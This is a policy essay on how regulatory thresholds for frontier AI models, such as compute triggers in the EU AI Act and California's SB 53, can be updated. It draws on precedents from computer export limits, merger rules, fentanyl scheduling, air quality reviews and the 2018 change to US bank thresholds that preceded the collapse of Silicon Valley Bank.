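Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the legislature delegate changes to the "non-essential elements" of a law. The law must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the delegated power. Only Parliament and the Council can decide the essential elements. In a 2012 case about border patrols at sea, the EU's Court of Justice treated rules as essential if they required political choices, such as weighing conflicting interests.

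A company could argue that the threshold of 10^25 operations is essential because in practice it strongly affects who bears the AI Act's heaviest duties. Lowering it to 10^23 could bring in hundreds of models. Choosing whether to cover a few companies or hundreds looks political.

But the threshold only creates a presumption, and the Center for Data Innovation points out that the Act's underlying definition contains no fixed figure. The legislature also explicitly allowed the Commission to amend the threshold. These are good reasons to treat 10^25 as non-essential.

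They also suggest how far the Commission can go. Raising the threshold to 10^26 because frontier models use more compute would apply the legislature's definition. Lowering it to 10^23 to cover every model with a certain dangerous ability, however far behind the frontier it is, would in effect replace that definition. That change is much more likely to be essential, and the Commission should leave it to Parliament and the Council.

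### Knowing before training

A company also needs to know what the law requires of it. Test results come only after training, so a law with a capability trigger can fairly impose duties when a company releases a model. But it would be unfair to punish the company for not taking precautions during training if nobody could have known that the model would pass the test.

A compute trigger gives earlier notice, except close to the threshold, where honest estimates may fall on either side. A cautious company in that position can assume it is covered. Judging coverage is harder for a company that modifies somebody else's model, because SB 53 adds the compute from the original training run to the total, and the original developer may never have published that figure. The EU's guidelines give such companies a substitute number, and California could do the same.

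Designation can give clear notice, because the regulator tells the company that its model is covered, but the duties have to start after that decision. If Congress made Trump's voluntary order mandatory but kept the benchmark classified, it would need to guarantee that companies could find out whether their models were covered before penalties could apply.

### Models that already exist

The Supreme Court held in *Bowen v. Georgetown University Hospital* (1988) that agencies cannot make retroactive rules unless Congress has expressly allowed it. If a company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations while the reporting threshold is 10^26, and an agency later lowers the threshold to 10^25, fining the company for not reporting the run before the change would be retroactive.

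Requiring the company to assess the model's risks if it keeps selling access is different, because it regulates the company's future conduct. The company may object that it would have trained a smaller model if it had known the model would be covered. That is a reason to give it time to comply, but a permanent exemption would leave out a dangerous model just because it was old. The EU gave providers of models already on the market two years to comply with its original rules, though a shorter period might suit a model that poses an urgent risk.

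An agency can also change a threshold while a company is training a model. The statute could apply the old threshold to duties that begin before the training run and the new one to later duties, such as reporting incidents. Six months' notice would cover most training runs, though companies may plan their computing infrastructure up to a year ahead. The FRONTIER Act delays threshold changes by 180 days, but officials could only raise the thresholds, so the delay would mostly keep companies under duties that the change would remove.

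The statute should specify whether a company can still face penalties for earlier violations after a threshold rises. Otherwise, a company under investigation could argue that the change ended the case.

Openly released models are harder to bring under a lower threshold because their developers cannot recall copies that other people have already downloaded. A developer can still be required to publish information such as a risk assessment long after release, but by then it is too late to require protection against theft.

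## How updating has worked for computer exports, mergers, drugs and air pollution

American courts usually let agencies revise a threshold, but agencies may not revise it in time. Several older US laws depend on numbers or lists that officials are supposed to keep current, and some have decades of revisions on record. The limit on exporting fast computers is the most similar to an AI compute threshold.

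### A speed limit on exports

The United States requires a licence to sell computers above a certain speed to some countries, because foreign militaries could use them to design weapons. Until 2006, the Commerce Department measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). MTOPS is a rate, unlike training compute, which is the total number of operations used to train a model. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) traces how the limit changed.

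| Date | Limit in MTOPS | Time since the previous change |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | about 2 years |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 23 months |
| July 1999 (announced) | 12,300 | 42 months |
| February 2000 (announced) | 20,000 | 6 months |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 7 months |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 4 months |
| January 2002 (announced) | 190,000 | 12 months |

The first two figures defined a supercomputer. The figures from 1996 onward apply to civilian buyers in a group of about 50 countries that included China, Russia and India. Military buyers in those countries had a lower limit until August 2000.

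The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years. It had to rise a long way, because by 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least thirty times the 1992 limit for unrestricted export.

The President left the limit unchanged for three and a half years, then announced five increases in two and a half years. Congress had given him the power to change it but set no deadline for doing so.

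Congress also slowed the increases. The defence authorization act for fiscal year 1998, passed in November 1997, made exporters notify the Commerce Department before selling a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to the countries in this group. If Commerce or one of several other agencies objected within ten days, the sale needed a licence. The President could raise this level, but the change took effect only 180 days after he sent Congress a report justifying it.

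The wait did not apply to the licence limit, so the limit and the notification level diverged. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, recorded the result in *Export Controls* (2000). In August 2000, President Bill Clinton raised the licence limit to 28,000 MTOPS immediately, but the notification level was due to stay at 12,500 until February 2001. A company selling a 20,000-MTOPS computer to China that autumn still had to give notice, and needed a licence only if an agency objected.

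If the right limit doubles each year, a six-month wait leaves the limit in force too low by a factor of about 1.4, which is tolerable. Congress nevertheless cut the wait to 60 days in October 2000, as the amended text in Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4604* shows. The FRONTIER Act would bring back a 180-day delay for AI thresholds.

In at least two later updates, most of the delay came from the executive branch, before Congress received anything. By then, the United States was coordinating its limits through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries. Its members agreed on a higher limit in December 2009, but the President's report did not reach Congress until February 2011, and the new limit took effect that June, according to *Export Controls for High Performance Computers* (2011) by the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls at the Commerce Department.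 Members agreed on another increase in December 2021, and Congress received the report in January 2023. Congress had 60 days to consider each report. The formal procedure also explains little of the delay with the European Commission's 10^25 threshold.

### Following the market

The 1998 act required each report to cover three subjects: whether other countries could supply computers up to the new limit, what military uses such computers had, and how those uses would affect US national security. GAO found that Clinton's August 2000 report covered 22 of 172 known military uses and did not assess the security effects of any of them. The report relied on a study that had said it lacked the information to judge which countries could put the computers to military use.

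The reports did not improve much. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) called for more thorough analysis after the increase to 190,000 MTOPS. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the President's latest report still did not fully address the three subjects. The increases went ahead anyway, so a duty to give reasons evidently does little when poor reasons have no consequences.

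Officials paid much closer attention to what manufacturers were about to sell. In August 2000, the industry expected computers with eight processors to reach 26,000 MTOPS early the next year, so the administration set the limit slightly higher, at 28,000. The 190,000 limit matched the speed of a popular server with 32 processors. In 2023, large servers were again approaching the limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) explains that member countries more than doubled it to leave room for a few years' growth.

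A limit that tracked military usefulness would have been very different. Engineers designed the F-22, an advanced American fighter plane, with a 958-MTOPS supercomputer. By August 2000, China could buy machines 29 times as fast without a licence. Officials had a good reason to allow this, because they could not realistically control computers that manufacturers were about to produce by the tens of thousands, but the computers were still just as useful for designing fighters.

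An agency in charge of an AI threshold could easily do the same. Counting new models is much easier than estimating the harm they could do, so a threshold meant to cover dangerous models may end up covering only the newest ones.

Wide availability is a good reason to raise an export limit but a poor reason to raise a reporting threshold for AI models. Refusing to license an American computer achieves little if the foreign buyer can get an equivalent one elsewhere, but a safety plan or an incident report is still useful when ten other companies have an equally capable model.

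### Ten years to replace the measure

Raising the limit could not fix the flaws in how officials measured speed. Buyers could link many ordinary computers, none of which needed a licence, into a cluster. By 2000, clusters built from readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit, and a research centre in India had built one. GAO concluded that the controls were ineffective and the measure outdated. MTOPS depended mainly on processor clock speed and ignored how quickly the computer could fetch data from memory or move it between processors.

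A 1995 study for the Commerce and Defense departments had already found MTOPS a poor basis for export controls, as McLoughlin and Fergusson recount. In January 2001, Clinton supported ending the controls because they lacked a meaningful measure, but he kept them, as the 1998 act required. The House rejected a repeal in May 2003 by 217 votes to 207.

Adjusted Peak Performance replaced the old measure in April 2006. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), the formula counts only high-precision arithmetic, the kind scientific simulations use. It multiplies the result by 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and by 0.3 for other processors. The new limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops (trillions of operations per second).

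For example, a vector computer that performs 1 trillion operations per second scores 0.9, so it is over the limit. An ordinary cluster that performs 2 trillion scores 0.6 and is under it. The new measure singled out the specialized machines that mattered most for national security and could still be controlled. Adopting it meant accepting that many clusters were beyond control, including Chinese ones already among the world's fastest computers.

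Officials changed the threshold several times a decade but took more than ten years to change the measure it was based on, even though their own experts had told them the measure was failing. Training compute could remain an AI trigger for just as long if an agency is allowed to adjust only the threshold.

The 2006 rule also revealed some forgotten thresholds. A provision on processing licence applications still referred to 500 MTOPS because officials had "repeatedly overlooked" it when they raised the main limit. One antiterrorism control still applied from 6 MTOPS, about the speed of the 1980s Intel 386 processor. Officials missed these thresholds even though they were all in one agency's rulebook. The 10^26 threshold appears in the laws of several states and a Korean decree, so an update is even more likely to miss one.

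### The AI Diffusion rule

In January 2025, the Bureau applied export controls to AI models themselves. Its AI Diffusion rule covered the weights, or trained parameters, of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) explains. A closed model is one whose developer doesn't publish the weights. Exporters would have needed government permission to send controlled weights to many countries.

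The rule's threshold could also rise without an amendment. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the rule exempted open models and any closed model less powerful than the best open one, even if the closed model had taken more than 10^26 operations to train. If a developer had published an open model more powerful than a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, the controls would no longer have applied to the closed model.

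This would have dealt with the availability problem, since guarding weights achieves little when anyone can download better ones. But it would also have let any open developer, including a foreign one, loosen American controls by publishing a strong model. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned that exempting open models could push other countries towards them, and that China would benefit as a leading source. The same exemption would make no sense in a safety law.

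The exemption was never properly tested. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports that the Bureau announced it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce the requirements due to take effect on 15 May 2025. The Bureau also promised a replacement. The automatic adjustment depended on a rule that a new administration could abandon within months, as President Trump had done with Biden's executive order.

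### Merger thresholds that rise by formula

Officials have no choice about when to update the dollar thresholds in the law on merger notification. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department and wait before completing it. The Commission must revise the act's thresholds every year in line with gross national product, a measure of the income of a country's residents (Federal Trade Commission, 2026).

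One of the main merger-reporting thresholds was originally $50 million. It rose from $126.4 million in 2025 to $133.9 million in 2026 (Kelley Drye, *FTC Revises Hart-Scott-Rodino Thresholds for 2026*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission announced the new figures on 14 January, and they took effect on 17 February. The thresholds tend to rise every year except in recessions, according to Foley & Lardner's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Reporting Threshold Increases by $7.5 Million After Latest Yearly Adjustment* (2026). With yearly adjustments, nobody has to persuade an agency to start a review, and companies have little to lobby about.

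The formula adjusts well for economic growth but does not measure competition. Suppose a company with 80% of a market wants to buy its only serious rival for $130 million. The deal would have been above the threshold in 2025 but is below it in 2026, though it would harm competition equally in either year. A formula also carries forward any error in the original number, so if $50 million was too high for some industries, its indexed equivalent is still too high.

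Indexing would suit the money thresholds in AI laws. At the 2026 rate of about 5.9% a year, the $500 million revenue test in SB 53 would rise to about $670 million in five years. Congress could have used a similar formula for the bank asset threshold that it eventually raised by statute in 2018.

A compute threshold would be much harder to index. Government statisticians calculate national product for many purposes, and two merging companies can't noticeably affect it. Nobody publishes an equally neutral figure for AI progress, and the companies that know the true compute totals have a stake in the result.

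Errors would also grow much faster in an AI formula than in the merger formula. If the merger formula overstated growth by one percentage point a year, the threshold would be about 3% too high after three years. If an AI formula assumed that the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold a year but it fell tenfold, the threshold would be 37 times too high after three years. A legislature could reduce the error by having officials check the formula against new models every year, but the officials would then need discretion to correct it.

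### Drugs that change faster than the list

The Controlled Substances Act usually lists banned drugs by name. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) can temporarily add a drug if it finds an imminent hazard to public safety, and the order can take effect the day it is published. This is about as fast as an update can be, but it was still too slow for fentanyl, a powerful synthetic opioid.

A chemist who slightly alters a listed molecule may get a drug with similar effects that is not on the list. From about 2016, new variants of fentanyl appeared faster than before, and the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) issued emergency orders for them as they emerged. When it reviewed 17 of these substances, the DEA gathered information from a limited number of jurisdictions on at least 492 overdose deaths. Each order could take effect quickly once issued, but the drug was already in circulation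 by then.

In February 2018, the DEA temporarily banned a whole class of fentanyl-related substances, defined by their chemical structure (GAO, *Synthetic Opioids*, 2021). Drug makers could no longer avoid a ban by slightly changing a molecule if the new version still fit the definition. But the class can include substances nobody has tested, some of which might be harmless or even useful as medicines.

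The temporary ban was supposed to end after two years, but Congress extended it to May 2021 and then several more times (Drug Enforcement Administration, 2024). The HALT Fentanyl Act made it permanent in 2025, more than seven years after it began (Congressional Research Service, 2025). The expiry dates made Congress revisit the ban, but it kept the ban each time. Agencies can therefore use a temporary power to act early, but drafters shouldn't assume that a temporary measure will end on schedule.

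A class-wide ban doesn't cover drugs outside the class. The DEA has since issued temporary orders for nitazenes, another family of synthetic opioids, according to Filter's *Why Would the Temporary Class-Wide Fentanyl Bans Ever Expire?*

A regulator that designates AI models one at a time could have the same trouble. If it designated version 2.0 of a model, the developer could release version 2.1 a month later, and the regulator would have to decide whether the designation still applied. It would do better to cover later versions in advance, as the FRONTIER Act's suspension orders would for some models.

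But a class of models is harder to define than a class of drugs. Chemists can tell from a molecule's structure whether it belongs to a class. Two AI models can have the same design and number of parameters but differ greatly in what they can do, and a regulator may have to test both to find out. However, leading AI companies usually announce new models under their own names, so a regulator should learn of them sooner than the DEA learns of a new street drug.

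### Air quality standards and the missed deadline

Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national limits on how much of certain pollutants, such as ozone, the air may contain. It must review each limit at least every five years and revise it if appropriate.

The reviews have often been late, and environmental and health groups frequently sue to enforce the timetable, according to Jenner & Block's *NAAQS* (2026). The EPA set an ozone limit of 0.075 parts per million in 2008 and then missed its next deadline. Earthjustice, a group of environmental lawyers, sued on behalf of four organizations to have a court set a new deadline, and the EPA adopted a stricter limit in 2015. A consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce, governs the timetable for the EPA's current nitrogen dioxide review, according to the agency's *Nitrogen Dioxide (NO2) Primary Standards*.

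The deadline mattered because outsiders could sue when the EPA missed it. The European Commission has no deadline for reviewing its compute threshold, so it is much harder to show that a review is late. A legislature that wants regular reviews should therefore set a deadline and say who may sue if the agency misses it.

Critics object that these lawsuits distort an agency's priorities. *The EPA’s Dereliction of Duty*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a group that favours less regulation, argues that missed deadlines let environmental activists set policy through settlements. The objection is partly right, because staff working to a court's timetable have less time for other problems. But a settlement that sets only a date still leaves the EPA to decide what the limit should be.

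For the same reason, a court-ordered review isn't necessarily a good one, and the pressure to finish can also reduce its quality. The Congressional Research Service's *Ozone and Particulate Matter Air Standards* (2020) reports that in 2018 the EPA announced ways to speed up its reviews and at the same time disbanded a panel of scientists that had advised on one pollutant. A bill in the U.S. Congress, the *Air Quality Standards Implementation Act of 2024* (2024), instead proposed a review every ten years.

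Five years is far too long to go without updating a compute threshold. The effect of a given amount of ozone on people's lungs hardly changes from year to year, so an old limit still protects people about as well as it did when the EPA adopted it. But training methods improve every year, which lets developers build equally capable models with less compute, so a fixed threshold misses more of the models it was meant to cover.

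An AI law would need a review at least once a year, and a lawsuit over a missed review could easily take longer than that. Rather than rely on lawsuits, legislators could write a default threshold into the statute. It would take effect automatically if the agency missed its deadline and stay in force until the agency finished its review.

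## The 2018 increase in the US bank threshold

Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, banks with at least $50 billion in assets had to meet stricter standards than smaller banks. The act had no formula to raise that threshold as the economy grew, and in 2018 Congress passed a law that raised the main threshold to $250 billion. Less than five years later, Silicon Valley Bank failed with about $212 billion in assets, more than four times the old threshold but below the new one.

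### The $50 billion trigger

Congress passed Dodd-Frank after the financial crisis of 2007–2009, when the US government rescued several large firms because it feared their failure would bring down others. Labonte and Perkins (2017), in *Bank Systemic Risk Regulation*, describe the duties the act imposed on banks that met the threshold. These banks had to take part in stress tests, which estimate whether a bank has enough capital to survive a crisis. They also had to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to get through a loss of funding, and write a "living will" explaining how regulators could close them safely. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, set the detailed standards.

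The trigger was automatic, so nobody first had to show that a particular bank was dangerous. In mid-2017 it covered 38 companies, from JPMorgan Chase, with $2.56 trillion in assets, to CIT Group, with about $50 billion. But it applied only to bank holding companies, which are parent companies that own banks, so it did not cover a bank without such a parent. Signature Bank, which also failed in 2023, avoided most of the rules for this reason, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174*.

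Some regulators thought the threshold was too low. The National Law Review reports that Daniel Tarullo, a Fed governor, said so in his final speech in April 2017 and pointed out that raising it would take legislation. But he also thought banks might need more capital, according to American Banker's *Six takeaways from Tarullo’s farewell address*.

Labonte and Perkins found that size was an imperfect guide to the danger a bank posed to others. Regulators also score banks on measures such as complexity and links to other financial firms, and they treat a bank that scores above 130 as important to the global financial system. At the end of 2015, Capital One had $334 billion in assets and a score of 20, while State Street had $224 billion and a score of 148. Every bank below $100 billion scored under 15, but the list of banks had no natural gap where a legislator could set the threshold. Size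 was also easy to measure and understand, while picking out banks individually would have made lawsuits likely.

A fixed dollar threshold also covers more banks as the economy grows. The International Center for Law & Economics' *The Trouble with Bright Lines in Financial Regulation* gives the example of the Durbin Amendment, which limits debit card fees. The amendment covered about 80 banks when Congress passed it and now covers roughly 130.

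This kind of drift could justify only a small part of the 2018 increase. If the $50 billion threshold had risen by 5% a year from 2010, it would have reached about $74 billion in 2018. Most of the rise to $250 billion came from a new judgement about which banks needed strict rules.

### What Congress changed

The *Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act* became law on 24 May 2018 and immediately freed banks with less than $100 billion in assets from most of the stricter standards. Banks with at least $250 billion remained subject to them, as did any bank that regulators classed as globally important, whatever its size. For banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion, the Fed had to run periodic stress tests but could choose whether to apply the other standards.

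By size alone, 12 of the 38 companies on the mid-2017 list were above $250 billion, 21 were between $100 billion and $250 billion, and five were below $100 billion. For more than half of the 38 companies, the law replaced automatic coverage with the Fed's judgement.

Congress gave the Fed broad discretion to apply any of the standards to banks in the middle group, by a general rule or by an order to a single bank, if the Fed finds this appropriate to protect financial stability or the bank's own soundness. This changed the default for a bank with $150 billion in assets, which had been covered unless Congress changed the law and is now covered only if the Fed decides it should be. Congress also required the Fed to vary the standards according to each bank's risk, which had been optional.

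The law left supervisors' general powers alone. They could still examine a bank of any size and order it to fix unsafe practices.

Supporters described the law as targeted relief that would help the economy grow, while opponents thought it needlessly cut protections to benefit large, profitable banks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act (P.L. 115-174)* (2018). The changes took effect after 18 months for banks above $100 billion, which gave the Fed until November 2019 to decide how to treat the middle group.

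### Categories, averages and waiting periods

In October 2019, the Fed sorted large banks into four categories. National Mortgage News' *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board* summarizes how the top categories work.

| Category | Which banks it covers |
|---|---|
| I | The eight US banks of global importance |
| II | Banks with at least $700 billion in assets, or at least $100 billion and a large international business |
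| III | Other banks with at least $250 billion, or at least $100 billion and a high figure on another measure of risk |
| IV | All other banks with at least $100 billion |

The Fed therefore did use its discretion over the middle group, but applied lighter rules. A Category IV bank faced the Fed's stress test every two years instead of every year, and had to test its own access to cash quarterly instead of monthly. Its holding company no longer needed a living will.

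A bank entered a category only when its average assets over four quarters passed the threshold. Averaging keeps one unusual quarter from moving a bank in or out of a category, but it also delays coverage of a fast-growing bank. Suppose a bank reports assets of $80 billion, $95 billion, $110 billion and $125 billion in four successive quarters. Its average passes $100 billion only with the last report, when its assets are already 25% over the threshold.

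The Federal Reserve later detailed the waiting periods that applied after a bank crossed the threshold. A bank that crossed by 30 September had to comply with the stress test rules from 1 January of the second calendar year afterwards, so one that did so in 2021 had to comply from January 2023. But the Fed tested Category IV banks only in even-numbered years, so the first test would be in 2024.

### Silicon Valley Bank outgrows the schedule

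Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology and life sciences companies, many of them start-ups funded by venture capital. Investors invested heavily in start-ups in 2020 and 2021, and the start-ups deposited the money at SVB. The bank used much of it to buy long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. According to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, 94% of SVB's deposits were above the limit for government insurance, so most of its customers' money was at risk if the bank failed.

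The bank's parent company, which held little besides the bank, grew as follows:

- end of 2018: about $57 billion in assets, already above the old threshold;
- end of 2019: $71 billion;
- February 2021: past $100 billion, at which point the Fed moved it to the group that supervises large banks;
- June 2021: a four-quarter average above $100 billion, which put it in Category IV;
- end of 2021: $211 billion;
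- end of 2022: $212 billion.

Silicon Valley Bank tripled in size in two years. The Fed later compared the rules that applied to the bank with those that would have applied without the 2018 law and the 2019 rules.

| Duty | Under the earlier rules | Under the rules in force |
|---|---|---|
| First capital plan | April 2019 | April 2022 |
| Living will for the parent company | From July 2019 | Not required |
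| First stress test by the Fed | 2020, then every year | 2024, then every two years |
| Subtracting paper losses on some bonds from capital | From 2021 | Optional |
| The bank's own tests of its access to cash | Monthly | Quarterly, from July 2022 |
| Liquidity coverage ratio | In full, before the failure | A reduced version, from October 2023 |

The liquidity coverage ratio requires a bank to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to cover 30 days of heavy withdrawals. Under the earlier rules, the full requirement and the one on paper losses applied to banks with at least $250 billion in assets or $10 billion in foreign exposure, a trigger separate from the $50 billion threshold. SVB passed the foreign exposure figure in the second quarter of 2020, so it would have had to meet both requirements. Critics who attribute the loss of these two rules to the increase from $50 billion to $250 billion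 are therefore mistaken, though the Fed removed the foreign exposure trigger in the same round of changes. The Fed adds that SVB might have kept its foreign exposure below $10 billion if crossing that line had still brought stricter rules.

The Fed estimates that Silicon Valley Bank would have fallen short of the full liquidity coverage ratio by about $8 billion in December 2022 and $14 billion in February 2023. It would have met the reduced version of the requirement in both months.

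The capital rule would have mattered less. Subtracting the paper losses would have cut SVB's main capital ratio at the end of 2022 from 12.1% to 10.4%, still well above the 7% it needed to avoid restrictions on dividends and bonuses. The earlier rule also counted losses only on bonds that a bank classed as available for sale. SVB had classed 78% of its securities as held to maturity, and neither set of rules subtracted losses on those.

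On 8 March 2023, SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at a loss and wanted to raise new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected to lose another $100 billion the day after. California regulators closed it on the morning of 10 March. An extra $14 billion in cash could not have met withdrawals on that scale. It could have helped only by making customers less afraid or by making the bank sell its bonds earlier.

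### Would stricter rules have saved the bank?

Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, ordered a review, which the Fed published on 28 April 2023. The review found that the bank's managers had failed to control its risks. It also found that supervisors had not understood how weak the bank was as it grew, and had been too slow to make it fix the problems they did find. The Fed's changes after the 2018 law had made matters worse, according to the review, by lowering standards, adding complexity and encouraging supervisors to be less assertive. But the review also said that higher requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure", though they would probably have made the bank more resilient.

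American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* disputes the last conclusion, giving inflation and the Fed's own interest rate increases the role that the review gives the 2018 law. Defenders of the law can also reply that supervisors would have learned little from stricter rules. When SVB failed, it already had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks.

The review's details support much of this reply. The Federal Reserve found that in three successive yearly examinations, supervisors noted weaknesses in how SVB handled interest rate risk, but they issued no formal finding on it until November 2022. In November 2021, they issued six findings on the bank's access to cash, yet they still rated it satisfactory on that subject the following August. They then spent more than seven months preparing an enforcement agreement, and SVB failed before they delivered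 it.

One of the stricter duties took effect in July 2022, before SVB collapsed. The bank had to test whether it could survive a loss of deposits, and it repeatedly failed its own tests. This broke a Fed regulation, but supervisors treated the shortfall as an "operational" matter. SVB's managers switched to less cautious assumptions, which hid part of the problem. Another test two years earlier might not have changed the outcome if supervisors had treated failing it the same way.

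Michelle Bowman, Barr's successor, commissioned an independent review that also found examiners were slow to act after they had identified risks, according to 杨 in *美联储拟大改银行监管机制，副主席Bowman：重组区域架构并调整资产门槛*. Bowman cited the review in a speech in October 2026 and blamed an unclear chain of responsibility and too many committees.

Supervisors were slow to act partly because of the threshold. In July 2018 the Federal Reserve raised its threshold for large-bank supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion, to match the new law. It estimates that this delayed closer supervision of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) by at least three years. The hours that supervisors planned to spend on SVB fell by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020, while the bank grew. When SVB moved to the large-bank group, the number of people supervising it rose from about eight to 20, but the new team needed time to learn about the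 bank. The team also inherited a satisfactory rating, which staff said made a downgrade harder.

They also described a "cliff effect". Before SVB reached $100 billion, supervisors avoided preparing it for the stricter standards because senior officials worried about applying those standards too early. Congress had explicitly preserved supervisors' power to act against unsafe practices at any bank, but the threshold still made them reluctant to use it.

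The two explanations therefore overlap. If the threshold had not been raised, a larger team could have studied SVB for several more years, but supervisors' conduct in 2022 gives reason to doubt that they would have used that time well. The Fed warned that it is difficult to separate the causes of a single failure.

### Raising the thresholds again

Since 2025, regulators and legislators have mostly discussed how to raise the bank thresholds further and keep them rising. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested adjusting them for inflation, while Bowman preferred to tie them to growth, according to S&P Global (2025). Bowman argued that this would "preserve the policy choice established when the threshold was initially set".

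If inflation ran at 3% a year and the economy, measured in current dollars, grew by 5%, a $100 billion threshold would rise after ten years to about $134 billion under Bessent's approach, which follows inflation, and $163 billion under Bowman's, which follows growth. Fed governor Christopher Waller supports indexing to growth because he thinks a bank's importance to the financial system depends on its size relative to the economy. *End the static around bank asset thresholds* (Mondres, 2026) quotes Waller and makes the same case on behalf of the American Bankers Association, whose members would benefit from higher thresholds.

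In November 2025, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted a rule that indexes several thresholds for small banks. In June 2026 it proposed raising the threshold for its own bank resolution plans from $50 billion to $100 billion and then adjusting it for inflation. The House has passed the Main Street Capital Access Act, under which regulators would regularly study and update thresholds. Senator Katie Britt also planned to introduce an indexing bill, according to *Sen. Britt to introduce GOP-led indexing bill* (Williams, 2026).

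Another House bill, H.R. 6553, would adjust thresholds, including those for the stricter Dodd-Frank standards, every five years in line with the size of the economy, according to a summary by Congress Docket.

The Fed may also update its categories, and Walker (2026), in *Fed tailoring review could ease requirements for six banks*, names American Express and the American operations of Deutsche Bank among the biggest beneficiaries. On 1 December 2026, EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) reported that the Fed was considering adjusting fixed thresholds in its own regulations every five years. It can't index the $250 billion threshold that way because Congress wrote that number into the statute.

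Some of the proposals would raise thresholds by far more than is needed to keep up with growth. In December 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, proposed raising the threshold for its "heightened standards" from $50 billion to $700 billion. According to PolicyRisk's *Bank Rules Loosen Up* (2025), this would cut the number of covered institutions from 38 to eight. A fourteenfold increase is a change of policy, whatever its merits, even if the new threshold is later indexed.

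Regulators have also proposed to restore one of the rules that SVB escaped. A March 2026 proposal would make certain large banks count paper gains and losses on some securities in their capital after a transition period (OCC, 2026). The proposal is part of a package that would lower capital requirements overall. Barr, who had ordered the review of SVB, cast the only Fed vote against the package.

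Indexing would have made no real difference to SVB. If the $100 billion threshold had grown by 5% a year from the end of 2019, it would have been about $110 billion two years later, when SVB had $211 billion in assets. An index corrects for slow growth across an industry, so it doesn't help with a single company that triples in size during the waiting periods.

### What the bank case suggests for AI

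The 2018 increase shows that legislators can use their power over a threshold to loosen a law as well as to tighten it. This largest change to the bank threshold freed companies from duties at a time when memories of the financial crisis had faded and the industry was doing well. The risk of loosening matters for AI because people often support update clauses in the expectation that thresholds will keep up with danger. The FRONTIER Act would go further than the bank law, since its power over the compute threshold could be used only to raise it. A legislature worried about loosening could require officials to publish which companies or models would lose coverage, and what risks those models pose, before any increase takes effect.

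Regulators may make little use of the discretion a legislature gives them. Once SVB passed $100 billion, the Fed could have applied any of the stricter standards to it by individual order. It left SVB on the ordinary Category IV schedule, even though the bank had tripled in size and supervisors were recording serious weaknesses. To act against a single company, a regulator has to build a case and defend it, while a threshold applies without anyone having to take responsibility. The European Commission's power of designation could go unused for the same reason. Legislators should therefore be cautious about accepting a higher threshold in exchange for a promise that regulators can still reach dangerous cases individually. As a safeguard, a statute could require officials to issue a written decision whenever a company shows certain warning signs, and to explain any choice not to act.

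A company can also cross a threshold long before the law's requirements take effect. SVB crossed the threshold in 2021, and its first stress test was due in 2024. AI companies can grow much faster than banks. SB 53's revenue test uses the preceding calendar year, so a company that earned $200 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 would not become a large frontier developer until January 2028. It could release several generations of models before then. A compute threshold avoids this delay because a single training run can cross it, with no averaging period. For financial tests, a law could count planned spending, as Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, or shorten the waiting period for companies already far over the threshold.

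Size was a poor proxy for the risk at SVB, and the Fed's additional measures didn't fix that. The 2019 categories also took account of international business, off-balance-sheet exposure, nonbank assets and short-term funding from financial markets and other large customers. None of these directly measured the share of deposits that were uninsured, which was 94% at SVB and 41% at other large banks. SVB's capital ratio, the most familiar measure of safety, was better than theirs. Drafters of AI laws who add benchmarks or user numbers to a compute threshold could also leave out the measure that turns out to matter. That is a reason to let officials add new measures, though SVB shows that someone also has to act on the results.

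These lessons are more worrying for AI because training compute is harder to track than a bank's assets. Banks report their assets every quarter, and outside auditors check their yearly accounts, so anyone could see SVB growing. Training compute has no comparable system of reports and audits, so a regulator might have to rely on an AI company to disclose that it had crossed a threshold.

A bank below the threshold also has supervisors, so when Congress raised the threshold, it reduced supervision of the banks it freed but did not end it. About eight people were supervising SVB before it reached $100 billion, and they had found some of its main weaknesses. The American frontier AI laws give no regulator a similar role at developers below their compute thresholds. If a legislature raised an AI threshold by the same factor, officials could lose their only regular source of information about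 the models no longer covered.

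## How companies act around a threshold

Many companies stop just short of a threshold, or merely report that they have, although Silicon Valley Bank grew past the $100 billion threshold. Economists have measured such avoidance under French employment law, US securities law and US banking rules, and it is usually modest.

### French firms with 49 employees

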